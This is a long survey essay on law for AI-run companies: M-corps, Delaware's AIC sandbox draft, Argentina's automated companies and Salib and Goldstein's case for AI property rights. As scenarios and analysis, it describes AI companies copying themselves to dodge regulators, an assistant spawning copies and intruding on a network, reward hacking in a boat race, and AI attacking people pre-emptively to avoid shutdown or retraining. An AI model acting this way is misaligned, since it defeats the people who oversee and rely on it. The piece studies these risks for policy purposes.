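The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of AI, revived the case for barring AI-run companies in late 2026. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) draws much the same distinction as Chesterman between inherent and instrumental reasons for making an AI a legal person. Much of the paper argues against the inherent case, on the ground that current AI systems are probably not conscious and lack the kind of consciousness that personhood requires. Its argument about companies concerns the instrumental case and does not depend on AI systems lacking consciousness.

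Those who hold this view think an AI that runs a company indirectly gains most of the benefits of personhood. Over several centuries, companies have acquired many of the rights that people have. In *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, Hoel (2026) calls AI-run companies a "massive shortcut" because the AI would inherit all these rights at once, including the right to spend money on elections. He expects some AI systems to use these rights to press for more. People readily see AI systems as human, and unlike a conventional company, an AI can argue its own case. Hoel holds that rights are fundamentally freedom from control, so each new right would make AI harder to govern. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue instead that some of these rights would make people safer.

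Hoel and Aguirre call these companies machine corporations, or M-corps. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) describes their main scenario, in which thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands, which already recognises DAOs, and do business in the United States or the European Union. When a regulator takes action against one of them, the group files court challenges all at once, moves whatever assets it can to sister companies, and forms new companies to hold them. The regulator then has to pursue a new set of defendants, each with its own right to go to court.

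This scenario applies LoPucki's point about copying to a lawsuit. Both versions assume that judges would treat the sister companies as separate, but LoPucki says that one person's control of several companies gives a court grounds to disregard the divisions between them, and a judge might reason the same way about companies run by one program. The scenario is also more plausible for money and data than for a shop, because a government can seize goods and premises within its territory.

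The worst that can happen to an M-corp is a fine or dissolution, since it has no person to imprison. Hoel and Aguirre conclude that it will break a rule whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected fine, so they describe M-corps as "tailor-made for anti-social work and skullduggery". Suppose a fraud would bring in $5 million and carries a one-in-four chance of a $10 million fine. The expected fine is $2.5 million, so a company that considered only money would go ahead. A human manager would also have to consider the chance of going to prison. The government could make the fraud unprofitable by raising the fine above $20 million, but only if the company had that much to lose.

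At least four American states have laws against AI personhood. Hoel and Aguirre think these laws do not address the problem, because the legal person in an M-corp is an ordinary company and the AI runs it. If Andon Market's founders turned it into a self-owning LLC, it could comply with such a ban.

### What they would require instead

Their main remedy is to require every company that a jurisdiction charters, or that operates there, to have at least one identifiable human who has real control over it and is responsible for what it does. This rule would prohibit LoPucki's algorithmic entities but still allow businesses to use AI. Andon Market could continue as it is. Bayern's LLC with four passive members would fail the test because none of the four could overrule the program. This makes the rule harder to evade than a ban on memberless companies, but a court would have to decide what counts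 as real control. For example, an owner who approves hundreds of the AI's orders a day without reading them could stop the company but might never do so.

Hoel and Aguirre make two further proposals that would help to connect an AI system's actions to a person. The first is a national register that gives each AI agent an identifier, like a car's number plate, linking it to a human supervisor. The second is a ban on AI reasoning that people cannot read. To show what an M-corp intended, a prosecutor might have to search millions or even billions of documents in the AI's reasoning records, and some developers are training models to reason in forms that are harder for people to follow. The ban would make those records usable in court, though there would still be as much to search. A developer that built an opaque agent anyway would bear more of the liability for any harm.

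They also suggest that the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, could update its rules to cut M-corps off from banks. Such a change might have more effect than a new company law, because a company that ignores its home registry still needs somewhere to keep its money.

Hoel and Aguirre acknowledge that they have not established how far one jurisdiction could restrict companies formed in another. They also acknowledge that their rule, which would in principle cover a Marshall Islands company that sells to Californians, could conflict with the internal affairs doctrine.

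They also do not know how to stop people from taking money to pose as the accountable human. LoPucki's evidence on nominee directors suggests that many people would do this. A paid stand-in is still better than nobody, because the police can question that person. LoPucki cites a 2011 study of corrupt companies in which investigators said that front men usually confess when the police pursue them, although this was not true of professional providers of company services. Even if a front man for an M-corp confessed, he might know nothing useful.

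### The reply that people already do this

The main objection is that companies run by people already do what these authors fear. LoPucki's own evidence includes an anonymous LLC, run by people, that built a $100 million house in Los Angeles in violation of numerous building rules, and the shell companies that people set up in the Panama Papers, a huge leak of offshore financial records. If human control did not prevent this, removing it may change little, and requiring one human in each company may not help much. Bayern's distinction between the abuse of a company and its structure also supports this objection.

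Some critics accept the comparison and draw a harsher conclusion from it. *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (Pasquale, 2024) calls the weakening of workers', consumers' and voters' rights the most important effect of corporate rights. Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026) similarly accuses the rich of using corporate personhood to escape accountability. Both oppose rights for machines, as Hoel and Aguirre do. But their argument implies that the trouble began with companies themselves, and a rule against M-corps would not address that.

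LoPucki, Hoel and Aguirre can answer that human control restrains companies even though it often fails. A company's managers can at least be sent to prison. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) supports this answer, noting that when the law treats corporations as persons, responsibility still leads back to identifiable people. The need for people also limits how far misconduct can spread. Each extra company in a human fraud needs someone to run it, who might make a mistake, lose their nerve or talk to the police. A program can add companies without involving more people who might expose the fraud.

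The answer on scale is the more persuasive of the two. The answer on prison depends on how often managers are imprisoned and whether the threat changes what they do. If prosecutors rarely charge managers, an M-corp and an ordinary company face much the same risk in breaking the law. Experiments can test the claim about ruthlessness by comparing how readily people and AI systems follow harmful instructions. LoPucki, Hoel and Aguirre can also point out that their remedies would restrain human wrongdoers. LoPucki expects compulsory disclosure of owners to expose bribery and money laundering as well as algorithmic entities, and expects resistance partly for that reason.

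Another reply is that governments can already shut these companies down. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) is mainly about AI systems that might one day deserve rights as natural persons, but it treats the problem of AI-run corporations as solved because governments can dissolve the companies they create. This holds for a single company in the state that chartered it, but an American state cannot dissolve a company formed in another state. Dissolution also ends only the company's legal identity and does not delete the software, which might already be running a sister company elsewhere.

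## The view that the state should create a supervised form of AI-run company

Some officials in Delaware want to let a few AI-run companies trade under state supervision for a limited time, and then decide whether to keep them. The state would create a new type of legal entity, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), and could close any AIC that misbehaved. The plan's main public advocates are Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, and John Nay. Nay co-wrote the *Science* essay on AI and legal entities with Gervais and now runs Norm Ai, a company that builds AI agents for legal and compliance work.

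In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that a ban on AI-run companies would fail, and that if the companies could not operate legally in the United States, the business would move offshore and onto anonymous networks that no court can reach. They would rather "wrap AI in legal form". A person harmed by an AIC could then sue a named defendant that has money, and officials could read the company's log to see what its AI agent had done. They add that the modern corporation and the public benefit corporation also met resistance when they were new.

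Both advocates have a stake in the plan. Norm Ai leads the state-industry partnership that is developing the framework, and Patibanda-Sanchez would chair the committee that admits companies to it. LoPucki's warning that governments earn money from chartering companies applies to Delaware more than to almost anywhere else.

An AIC is also less useful to victims as a defendant than it first appears. If Luna cheated a supplier today, the supplier could sue Andon Labs. If Andon Labs put the shop into an AIC, the supplier would have to sue the AIC, which might have less money. An AIC gives victims a new defendant only where the AI system would otherwise have had no owner, and a founder who wants that arrangement is unlikely to apply for state supervision. The draft does not change whether Bayern's LLCs are lawful. An AIC could add a cash reserve, complete records and a regulator with the power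 to act, so the case for it depends on the details of the bill.

### How an AIC would work

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated 2 June, would set up a regulatory sandbox, which lets businesses test something new for a limited time, under supervision and with some of the usual rules lifted. A Delaware company would apply to a committee, explaining what it wants to test, what could go wrong and how it would end the test. If the committee agreed, the company would form an AIC and become its only member.

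The AIC's manager must be an AI agent, which the draft defines as software that makes autonomous decisions in pursuit of set goals "without routine human supervision or intervention". The manager is also the company's legal agent, although a computer program cannot be an agent under the Restatement of Agency. The draft presumes that the AI agent intended its actions and their reasonably foreseeable consequences, but only the member can sue to enforce the company's rights. If the AIC loses its manager, perhaps because a developer has withdrawn the model, the member must run the business and appoint another AI agent within 30 days, whereas Bayern's self-owning LLC would have nobody to do this.

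An AIC can pursue any lawful purpose except banking, but it must file a reasonably detailed statement of that purpose and has no power to act outside it. An ordinary Delaware LLC, by contrast, can take up almost any lawful business without telling the state what that business is.

The AI agent and the member must each document every action they take in a signed record. The sandbox's definition of "record" includes everything the agent receives as input or produces as output. The member must keep these records for at least two years after leaving the sandbox. That is too short, because some people with claims against a dissolved AIC would have three years to sue after it published a notice of its dissolution, and the member could lawfully destroy the evidence before they sued.

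Before dealing with anyone, the AIC must disclose who its member is and how to contact that member, when the test will end, where to complain, and that the member is protected from liability. It must also explain that Delaware does not endorse the test. Anyone who then does business with the AIC accepts that disputes can be heard only in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company cases.

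The draft also restricts whom an AIC may deal with. A participant may test its innovation only with a "counterparty", defined as an "entity", and the definition of "entity" excludes individuals. Read literally, this would let an AIC sell candles to a hotel but not to a passer-by, so Andon Market could not become an AIC. The restriction may be a drafting mistake, since the same text tells counterparties to take consumer complaints to the Attorney General. If it is deliberate, it protects the public from much of the risk, but the test would not show how AI-run companies treat ordinary customers.

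Humans must fill two roles. The application must name an individual as the point of contact with the state, and the AIC must have a "member representative", an individual who acts for the member. The company's registered agent, who receives lawsuits on its behalf, must keep the representative's details. One person could hold both roles, and neither role makes them an owner or liable for the AIC's debts.

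### Capital and the member's shield

An AIC must be "adequately capitalized" at all times. Under § 81-102 it must be able to continue in business, have enough capital for the business it does, and pay its debts as they fall due. It must also satisfy two numerical conditions:

- total assets > total liabilities + minimum capital amount
- cash and cash equivalents ≥ minimum capital amount

Liabilities here include contingent ones, such as a pending lawsuit the company might lose. If the minimum were $100,000 and the AIC owed $250,000, it would need more than $350,000 in assets, of which at least $100,000 would have to be cash or something close to it. The draft leaves the minimum to the Secretary of State, so readers can't tell from the text whether an AIC could pay for a serious accident. Critics of the bill say one of their main worries is that AICs would have too little capital.

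In return for this capital, § 81-303 gives the member strong protection from liability. Like a member of an LLC, the member does not owe the company's debts merely because it is a member. If the AIC was adequately capitalised when the harmful act took place, the member also escapes liability under agency law, and a court cannot hold it liable solely because the AIC was its instrument. This added protection is significant because a victim would naturally make those arguments when one company sets up another to do its business.

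The member loses the shield if the member used the AIC for fraud or a "willful violation of law", or let the AIC do business that the member knew or should have known was outside the stated purpose. The draft's definition of "willful" covers someone who merely should have known that the conduct was of a prohibited kind. A careless member could be liable, so the shield is narrower than Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez's summary suggests.

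A harder case arises when the member was not careless. Suppose an AIC with $400,000 in assets passes the capital test, and its AI agent then cheats a supplier out of $2 million in a way that the member had no reason to expect. Under § 81-303, the supplier can collect only from the AIC. But § 81-402 obliges the member to add capital whenever the AIC needs it to stay adequately capitalised, and § 81-403 lets a creditor enforce that duty. Once the AIC owes $2 million, it fails the test, so on this reading the member would have to make up the difference and would have hardly any limited liability.

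A court might instead give priority to the shield, which rules out liability "by way of contribution or otherwise". The supplier would then bear most of the loss. The draft therefore leaves open who pays for an AI agent's misconduct, which is the main thing a law of this kind has to settle.

### Supervision, time limits and secrecy

The committee would have ten voting members, including the Secretary of State, the Attorney General, the Chief Justice of the Delaware Supreme Court and the chair of the state's AI Commission. The others would be lawyers, people with experience of AI, and two people the Secretary of State chooses. The committee could exempt an applicant from particular rules if the agency that enforces them agreed, but not from criminal or consumer protection law.

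The Secretary of State or a deputy supervises participants day to day, as Sandbox Administrator. The Administrator can immediately suspend a participant and order its AIC dissolved if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the participant has broken the law or is about to. The Administrator can also do this if the participant goes beyond its approved purpose or harms the interests of Delaware's residents. The participant can appeal to the committee but cannot appeal the committee's decision to a court. The Court of Chancery can also dissolve an AIC for cause at the request of a creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General. Appeals from that court go to the Delaware Supreme Court, so the Chief Justice might have to rule on a company that he or she had voted to admit.

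Dissolving a company does not stop its software, as the debate over M-corps showed. The draft therefore requires applicants to swear that they are technically able to shut down the AI agent, and to describe how they would do so in an emergency. This is a clear advantage over relying on company law alone, but it works only if the applicant can and will stop the agent.

These powers are temporary. Each test may last up to 24 months, the sandbox closes 30 months after it opens, and the whole act expires 36 months after the governor signs it, unless the legislature extends it. Officials may take up to six months to open the sandbox, and if they take all six, the sandbox and the act will end together. The committee's final report is not due until six months after the last test ends, so the legal duty to write it could lapse before it is due. The draft therefore doesn't guarantee the "full record"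 that Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez promise legislators for deciding what to do next.

It is also unclear what would happen to an AIC that still existed when the act expired. An AIC has "perpetual duration", and the end of its test is not on the list of events that dissolve it, so it could continue to exist with no statute to govern it.

The public would see little of what happens in the sandbox, although Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe it as a way to test AI commerce "in daylight". Delaware's public-records law would not apply to anything a participant submits to the committee, including its regular reports. Officials could share these records with other regulators, auditors and grand juries, and use them in enforcement cases. Everyone else would see the AIC's founding certificate, which names the member and states the purpose, and whatever general findings the committee chose to publish.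 The certificate is an improvement on the ordinary Delaware LLC, which need not name its owners publicly. But a business about to sign a contract with an AIC would have no right to learn how many complaints the state had received about it. Trade secrets deserve protection, but secrecy about accidents is harder to justify in an experiment meant to inform a public decision. Quinn identifies transparency as the big question about the proposal.

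### Whether a human being must own an AIC

Under the draft, an AIC dissolves when it has no member, and its operating agreement cannot change this rule. This prevents a founder from using Bayern's technique on the AIC itself by withdrawing and leaving the software in charge.

The technique might still work if it were applied to the AIC's member instead of the AIC itself. The member may be an individual or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or LLC, though only an organisation may apply to the sandbox. One AIC cannot own another, but the Delaware General Assembly's draft contains no rule about who owns the member. A founder could set up Bayern's circular pair of LLCs, with a program in charge of both, and have one of them apply. The AIC would then have a member, as the draft requires, but no human would own that member.

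The founder would still need the committee's approval. The committee may ask for any information, must see the criminal and regulatory history of the applicant's "key personnel", and can add conditions. A diligent committee would probably ask who was behind the applicant. It would be less likely to notice a later change, because the draft does not require a report when the member itself changes owners.

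The chain of ownership does not have to end with a human. Hoel and Aguirre's rule that an identifiable person must have real control would exclude the circular design, but the draft leaves that decision to the committee. A clause requiring every applicant to name its beneficial owners and report any change would fix most of this problem without changing the rest of the scheme.

### Where the Delaware bill stands

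The proposal goes back to 2025, when Delaware's legislature passed a joint resolution directing the state's AI Commission to work with the Secretary of State on a sandbox for AI agents. The June 2026 draft has no bill number and names no sponsor. It would need approval from three-fifths of the members of each house because it imposes a tax of $1,000 a year on every AIC.

James Comer, the chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, on 26 October to ask for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Quinn reported on 19 November that Delaware was still considering the law. The draft was written for a legislature whose regular session ended in June, so the new legislature, which meets in January 2027, would have to take it up afresh.

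### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's government set out to create a permanent form of company with far fewer conditions. President Javier Milei's deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, is promoting a company law to replace the one from 1972. Article 14 of the May 2026 draft, *Ley General de Sociedades* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional), introduces the *sociedad automatizada*, or automated company. This is a company of any ordinary type that operates through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees to run normally. It must state this in its bylaws and include the word "Automatizada" in its name.

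The definition depends on who does the work, not on who makes the decisions. A company with three human directors and no staff could qualify, but a company that ran a shop like Andon Market could not, because its shop staff are people, even though an AI system manages them.

The draft requires every company's bylaws to specify who administers and represents it. Common types of company must also publish the names of the members of their administrative body. However, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026), the original bill let AI systems make administrative decisions and did not require a responsible human. It also recognised DAOs that run wholly or partly by themselves.

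The automated company is liable, with its own assets, for damage that its AI systems cause. It therefore cannot escape liability by blaming the software, but this does not help a victim if the company has no assets. The owners lose only what they agreed to contribute, even if the company owes wages or taxes. If somebody uses the company to break the law or defeat other people's rights, a court may disregard the company's separate legal status and hold its owners or controllers responsible, and the victim need not prove an intention to defraud. Under the draft, courts are to use this power sparingly. The draft also bans partners from lending their names to hidden owners, and makes those who do so liable without limit. These safeguards apply to all companies, and Article 14 adds none for companies run by software.

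| | Delaware draft (June 2026) | Argentine government's draft (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Duration of the scheme | Temporary test | Permanent |
| Defining feature | An AI agent as manager | No need for employees |
| Owners | One member, which may be another company | One or more partners, which may be other companies |
| Permitted business | Stated purpose only, and no banking | Any lawful activity, unless the bylaws set limits |
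| Special capital rule | Minimum set by the Secretary of State | None in Article 14 |
| Special record-keeping | Signed record of every action | None in Article 14 |
| Closure for wrongdoing | On reasonable suspicion, or by court order | If crime is the company's main and continuing business |

The last row of the table matters most for crime. Delaware could stop an AIC before it did any harm. Under the general rule in the Argentine draft, an automated company that ran a genuine business but occasionally committed fraud could be sued, but it would not be dissolved for the fraud.

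### The objections and the government's retreat

Sturzenegger defended the bill before a Senate committee on 24 June. He saw no reason to think that such companies would be less safe, according to *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* (Ybarra, 2026). LoPucki had given several reasons to think they would be, the first being that nobody inside such a company can go to prison. *La sociedad automatizada es lo que Argentina necesita* (2026), an opinion piece in Diario Panorama, supported the reform as a way to attract investment in the digital economy.

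*Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (Muñoz, 2026) reports that the hearing raised doubts about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs. The concern about control has some basis in the government's draft, which forbids company registries to issue rules that restrict or add conditions to what the law allows. A registry that noticed automated companies moving suspicious sums could report them, but could not on its own demand more information from all such companies before registering them.

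In *Milei vs. Harari*, the lawyer and columnist Tomeo (2026) used an exchange between the historian Yuval Noah Harari and President Milei to ask whether Argentina was moving towards a new kind of company law. Tomeo was cautious, arguing that innovation should not become an excuse to weaken principles that have worked for decades.

Ybarra (2026) reported in *Senado* that the bill then stalled until the ruling party revived the committee debate on 11 August. On 19 August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the party's senators, announced that automated companies would need somebody responsible for them after all. She told the committee that she wanted to avoid a "disaster" that nobody would answer for.

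Bullrich's proposal was weaker than the requirement for a human being that newspapers described. She wanted the administrative body to include at least one legal person (*persona jurídica*) competent to control automated systems. In Argentine law, this term means an organisation, such as another company. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) likewise reports that the responsible party could be either a human being or a legal person. Unless the final wording rules it out, a second company with no people making its decisions could supervise the first. Argentina would then have the same gap as Delaware, where the law requires somebody above the AI-run company, but not necessarily a human being.

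On 20 August the bill was still in committee, and its supporters did not expect the full Senate to vote before the second week of September. There is no known record of a committee report or a vote since then.

### A rival bill built on human responsibility

A competing bill in the lower house would allow automated companies but require a person to answer for each one. Under the Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, every company must have at least one identifiable, responsible human who lives in Argentina. It must also disclose every person who owns more than 10 per cent of it or otherwise controls it. The bill expressly forbids using layers of companies, contracts or technology to avoid this disclosure, so a circle of companies that owned one another would not meet the requirement.

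An automated company would have to appoint a permanent compliance officer, who would answer for the lawful operation of the AI system and for the company's duties to tax authorities, workers and consumers. If the post stayed empty for more than 30 days, the company would lose limited liability for obligations that arose during the vacancy, and the directors and owners who had tolerated it would have to pay those debts themselves. This would give them a strong reason to keep the post filled, even if no regulator had noticed it was empty.

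The bill also requires records that would let a court reconstruct important automated decisions. Larger or riskier companies would need insurance against harm their systems might do, while small ones would be exempt. Companies could enter their most important AI systems in a voluntary register, and in return the law would presume that the compliance officer had been diligent. If a DAO operated anonymously, those who governed it in practice or profited from it would face unlimited liability.

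These rules are not especially hostile to business. The bill presumes that using AI to run a company is lawful, and it provides for low-risk companies to be registered within 24 working hours once they have identified their owners.

The supervised form would also discourage people from acting as the paid stand-ins who worried Hoel and Aguirre. A nominee director often signs papers believing the risk is small, but this compliance officer would be personally responsible for what the AI system did. A poor person might still take the job for a fee, and a victim could then recover little unless the company was large enough to need insurance.

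The article on compliance officers is also weak because it makes the officer responsible without stating any power to overrule the AI system or switch it off. Bullrich's amendment requires competence to control the system but does not require that a human being have it. Delaware's draft at least requires the applicant to swear that it can stop the agent. A law that required a named person, as the rival bill does, and a way to stop the AI system, as Delaware's draft does, would come close to the rule that Hoel and Aguirre want and would still allow an AI system to run the business.

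## The view that rights of contract and property would make AI less violent

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, think an AI system is most dangerous when it has nothing to lose. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they propose protecting people by giving advanced AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue. Their argument does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

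They fear a danger much worse than fraud, an AI that tries to destroy humanity or permanently overpower it. Such an AI would have goals that conflict with people's and could anticipate what people will do. It would be strong enough to have some chance in a fight, but not to be sure of winning. It need not be malicious, because developers shape an AI's goals only indirectly, by rewarding certain behaviour in training. In one case, developers rewarded an AI for hitting balloons along the course of a video-game boat race. It learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same balloons repeatedly, and never finished the race.

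### The game when AI has no rights

Under present law, an AI system is its owner's property. If it pursues goals its owner does not share, the owner has a commercial reason to retrain or replace it, and the courts and police would back the owner. Retraining or replacement would prevent the AI from achieving its goals, so it has a reason to act first.

Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between two players, humans and AIs, who can each attack or ignore the other. A human attack means shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. An AI attack means anything that stops people from pursuing their own goals. Each side would try to make its attack permanent, since a surviving opponent could strike back. The table gives the AI's payoff first:

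| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

The numbers are illustrative, and only their order affects the result. If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is therefore better for the AI whatever humans do, and the same is true for humans. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked.

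Threatening to punish the AI does not help, because it already expects people to shut it down. A legal right not to be deleted might help, but not reliably. Suppose this right led people to exploit the AI instead of destroying it, leaving it with 1,500 of the 5,000. The AI would obey, since fighting would bring it only 1,000, and people would keep 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. This works only if the AI gets more than 1,000 and people get more than 3,000, so there must be more than 4,000 to divide. Every unit the AI gained would be one that people lost, so it would have good reason to doubt that they would keep their promise.

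### What repeated trade changes

Salib and Goldstein put contracts at the centre of their proposal because a trade can leave both sides better off. They have in mind ordinary bargains rather than a contract not to fight, which would be useless because no court would be left to enforce it if one side broke it and won. An AI might, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. Today it could not enforce that bargain, and its owner could take the proceeds.

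A single sale also poses a dilemma. In their example, an honest sale is worth 3 to each side and no sale is worth 1. Without a court, a buyer who takes the goods without paying gets 5 and the seller gets nothing. A court that awards damages and costs reduces the cheat's payoff to 2, so both sides prefer honesty.

Honest sales can be repeated, whereas a decisive attack happens only once. After 1,667 sales each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack. The larger game then looks like this:

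| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI trades** | 0 / 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Peace is now the best outcome for both sides, but it is not guaranteed. A side that expects an attack should still attack, because a payoff of 1,000 is better than nothing. Salib and Goldstein accept this, and recommend granting the rights early, while people could still exploit AI systems without much risk. People would be sacrificing that advantage, so granting the rights would be a believable sign that they meant to cooperate.

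The argument also works only if both sides expect to keep trading for a long time. The model fixes an attacker's total at 5,000, however much it has already earned from trade. A real attacker would keep its past earnings and compare an attack only with the trade still to come. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means counting later gains for less, and say that including it would generally just mean that more sales were needed. That is true only if the discount is tiny. Suppose that before each new sale there was a one-in-a-thousand chance that people would revoke the AI's rights. Even endless trade would then be worth only 3 ÷ 0.001, or 3,000, which is less than the 5,000 from attacking. With these payoffs, trade would be worth more than an attack only if the chance were below 0.06 per cent per sale. The limit would be higher if each sale were worth more, but an AI that expected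 to lose its rights soon would still have little reason to delay an attack.

The evidence that trade promotes peace comes from human conflicts. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. These findings make it plausible that trade promotes peace, but unlike people, AI can copy itself, and a very capable AI might not depend on others' work in the ways people do.

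### Which rights the AI would have

The right to make contracts would be of little use to an AI without the right to own property, since anyone could take what it had earned. The AI would also need the right to sue people who harmed it or its property, because otherwise they could dictate terms by threatening to destroy it. Companies already have all these rights.

Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs rights to reproduction, self-improvement or privacy, because sudden or secret growth in an AI's numbers or abilities could upset the balance. They take no firm position on political rights. Foreign companies and non-citizens in the United States have secure contracts even though they lack some or all political rights, so an AI might not need the vote to trade safely.

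Supporters of this view would also attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AI systems to buy weapons or political influence, and require them to record how they use computing power. It could also make them give regulators copies of their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. An AI that broke these rules could lose money or permission to trade. The same reasoning applies to ordinary crime, because a fine can deter an AI only if it owns something.

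### Turning the rights into a company

These rights need a holder, and it is hard to say where one AI ends and another begins. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp", a new kind of company that humans would own and AI systems would run.

Each A-corp would have a secure digital certificate, and the law would treat an act as the company's own only if it carried that certificate. The owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other AI systems. If a shop like Andon Market were an A-corp, Luna could let one agent order candles without letting it borrow money.

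Arbel and colleagues illustrate the need for this with a story set in 2030. A man lets his AI assistant fix his slow internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheaper agents. Three months later, FBI agents tell him that his home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. By then the cheap agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the agent that approved the connection.

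### Finding the humans behind an AI

Arbel and colleagues use the term "thin" identity for the task of connecting an AI's actions to the people responsible for it. The developer is not always the right person to blame. Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, points out that somebody else may have retrained the model or merged it with another, and that anyone can run open-source agents on their own machine.

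In an A-corp, the certificate would identify the company, and the law would require the company to have identifiable human owners, who could be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) cites Argentina's bill as a sign that the idea is no longer hypothetical. But the Argentine government's draft does not guarantee this link to a human.

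The certificate is more useful for tracing business deals than crimes. An AI would need it to sign a lease, but not to break into a network, so the FBI agents in the story might still find no signature. Arbel and colleagues do not think voluntary adoption would be enough, and suggest requiring the certificate when AI systems buy computing power or enter the American market. Investigators could then trace an intruder through the A-corp that had paid for its computing power, unless the AI ran on a stolen computer or one that its user owned.

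Having a human owner also doesn't guarantee that a human is in charge. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper in which Shruti Rajagopalan observes that non-human legal persons, from Roman associations to Hindu idols, have always acted through human officeholders. These people could be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An A-corp's owner, however, might know nothing about a decision that caused harm.

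### Telling one AI from another

Arbel and colleagues think that holding people liable will not be enough, because even a careful owner can fail to foresee what an AI will do. They compare the AI to a Wal-Mart employee who commits murder. Wal-Mart may share the blame, but the law also needs to deter the employee, who can prevent the crime by not committing it. To deter an AI in the same way, people must be able to tell which AI acted. Arbel and colleagues call this "thick" identity, which means sorting AI systems into lasting units that each have consistent goals.

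They illustrate the difficulty with the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna takes the blame whenever Betty does something wrong, and Betty does not care about Anna, punishment will not deter Betty. If instead both twins are content as long as either of them succeeds, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and give her own money to Betty before a court can take it, so the court would have to punish both. Copies of an AI that share a goal resemble the twins in this second case.

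The A-corp scheme would work without anyone inspecting an AI's goals. Every AI needs money, energy and computing power, which the company would hold. A manager that gave wide permissions to an AI with different goals might lose these resources, so it would have a reason to test and audit the systems it worked with. Companies that did this badly would run out of money and close. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving companies to behave like single actors and take care to avoid lawsuits, because paying damages would set back their goals.

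This explains why AI systems with different goals would separate, but not why those with the same goal would stay in one company. Ten copies of a program could run ten A-corps, each with a paid stand-in as its owner, and shift money among them, as in Hoel and Aguirre's scenario.

Another difficulty is deciding how much power the law should give an A-corp's owner over its AI manager. In Salib and Goldstein's original argument, the AI keeps what it earns. If the owner could withdraw the money or replace the manager at will, the AI would again have little to lose and a reason to resist. If the owner could do neither, nobody inside the company could stop an AI that had turned to crime.

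### If the AI is much stronger than people

Salib and Goldstein admit that their proposal would not restrain an AI that needed nothing from people and could defeat humanity while losing almost nothing. If such a system came first, they write, "We are dead either way." They think an AI would have to be extremely powerful to reach that point, because war destroys things the winner would want.

In their example, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side could then expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both would do better with a peaceful division that gave each of them more than that. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 90 per cent, it could expect 72 per cent from a war and people only 8 per cent. Both could still gain by avoiding war, but people might have to accept little more than 8 per cent. The argument shows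 how peace could last between unequal sides, but the terms could still be bad for the weaker one.

Trade could also continue after AI systems become better than people at every task. Suppose a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, when she could otherwise earn $500. An accountant needs an hour but charges $300, so the lawyer comes out $200 ahead by hiring the accountant. An AI might likewise pay people to maintain its servers and use its own computing power for something more valuable.

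Unlike the lawyer, an AI that can copy itself is not short of time, so it would hire people only if something else were scarce. If computer chips were scarce, people would be useful because they do not consume chips. If energy were scarce, the AI would gain by taking the energy that people need. Salib and Goldstein write that it would then have an incentive to "let humans starve in the dark". Nobody can be sure which resource will run short, so this part of the argument gives reason for hope but not much security.

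An AI might also use its rights to become rich and eventually too strong to need people. Salib and Goldstein reply that conflict is almost certain without rights, so at worst the rights would delay it. They accept that people might then face a stronger enemy, but they would use the extra time to enforce the duties and build defences, such as a way to cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked.

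Their reply depends on the first table being right. They acknowledge that each side might instead be willing to stay peaceful if it trusted the other. If so, rights could give power to an AI that would never have attacked. They believe that people can reliably control only weak systems, for which rights would make little difference. Someone who expects control to work on stronger systems too has much less reason to accept the bargain.

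### If crime pays better than trade

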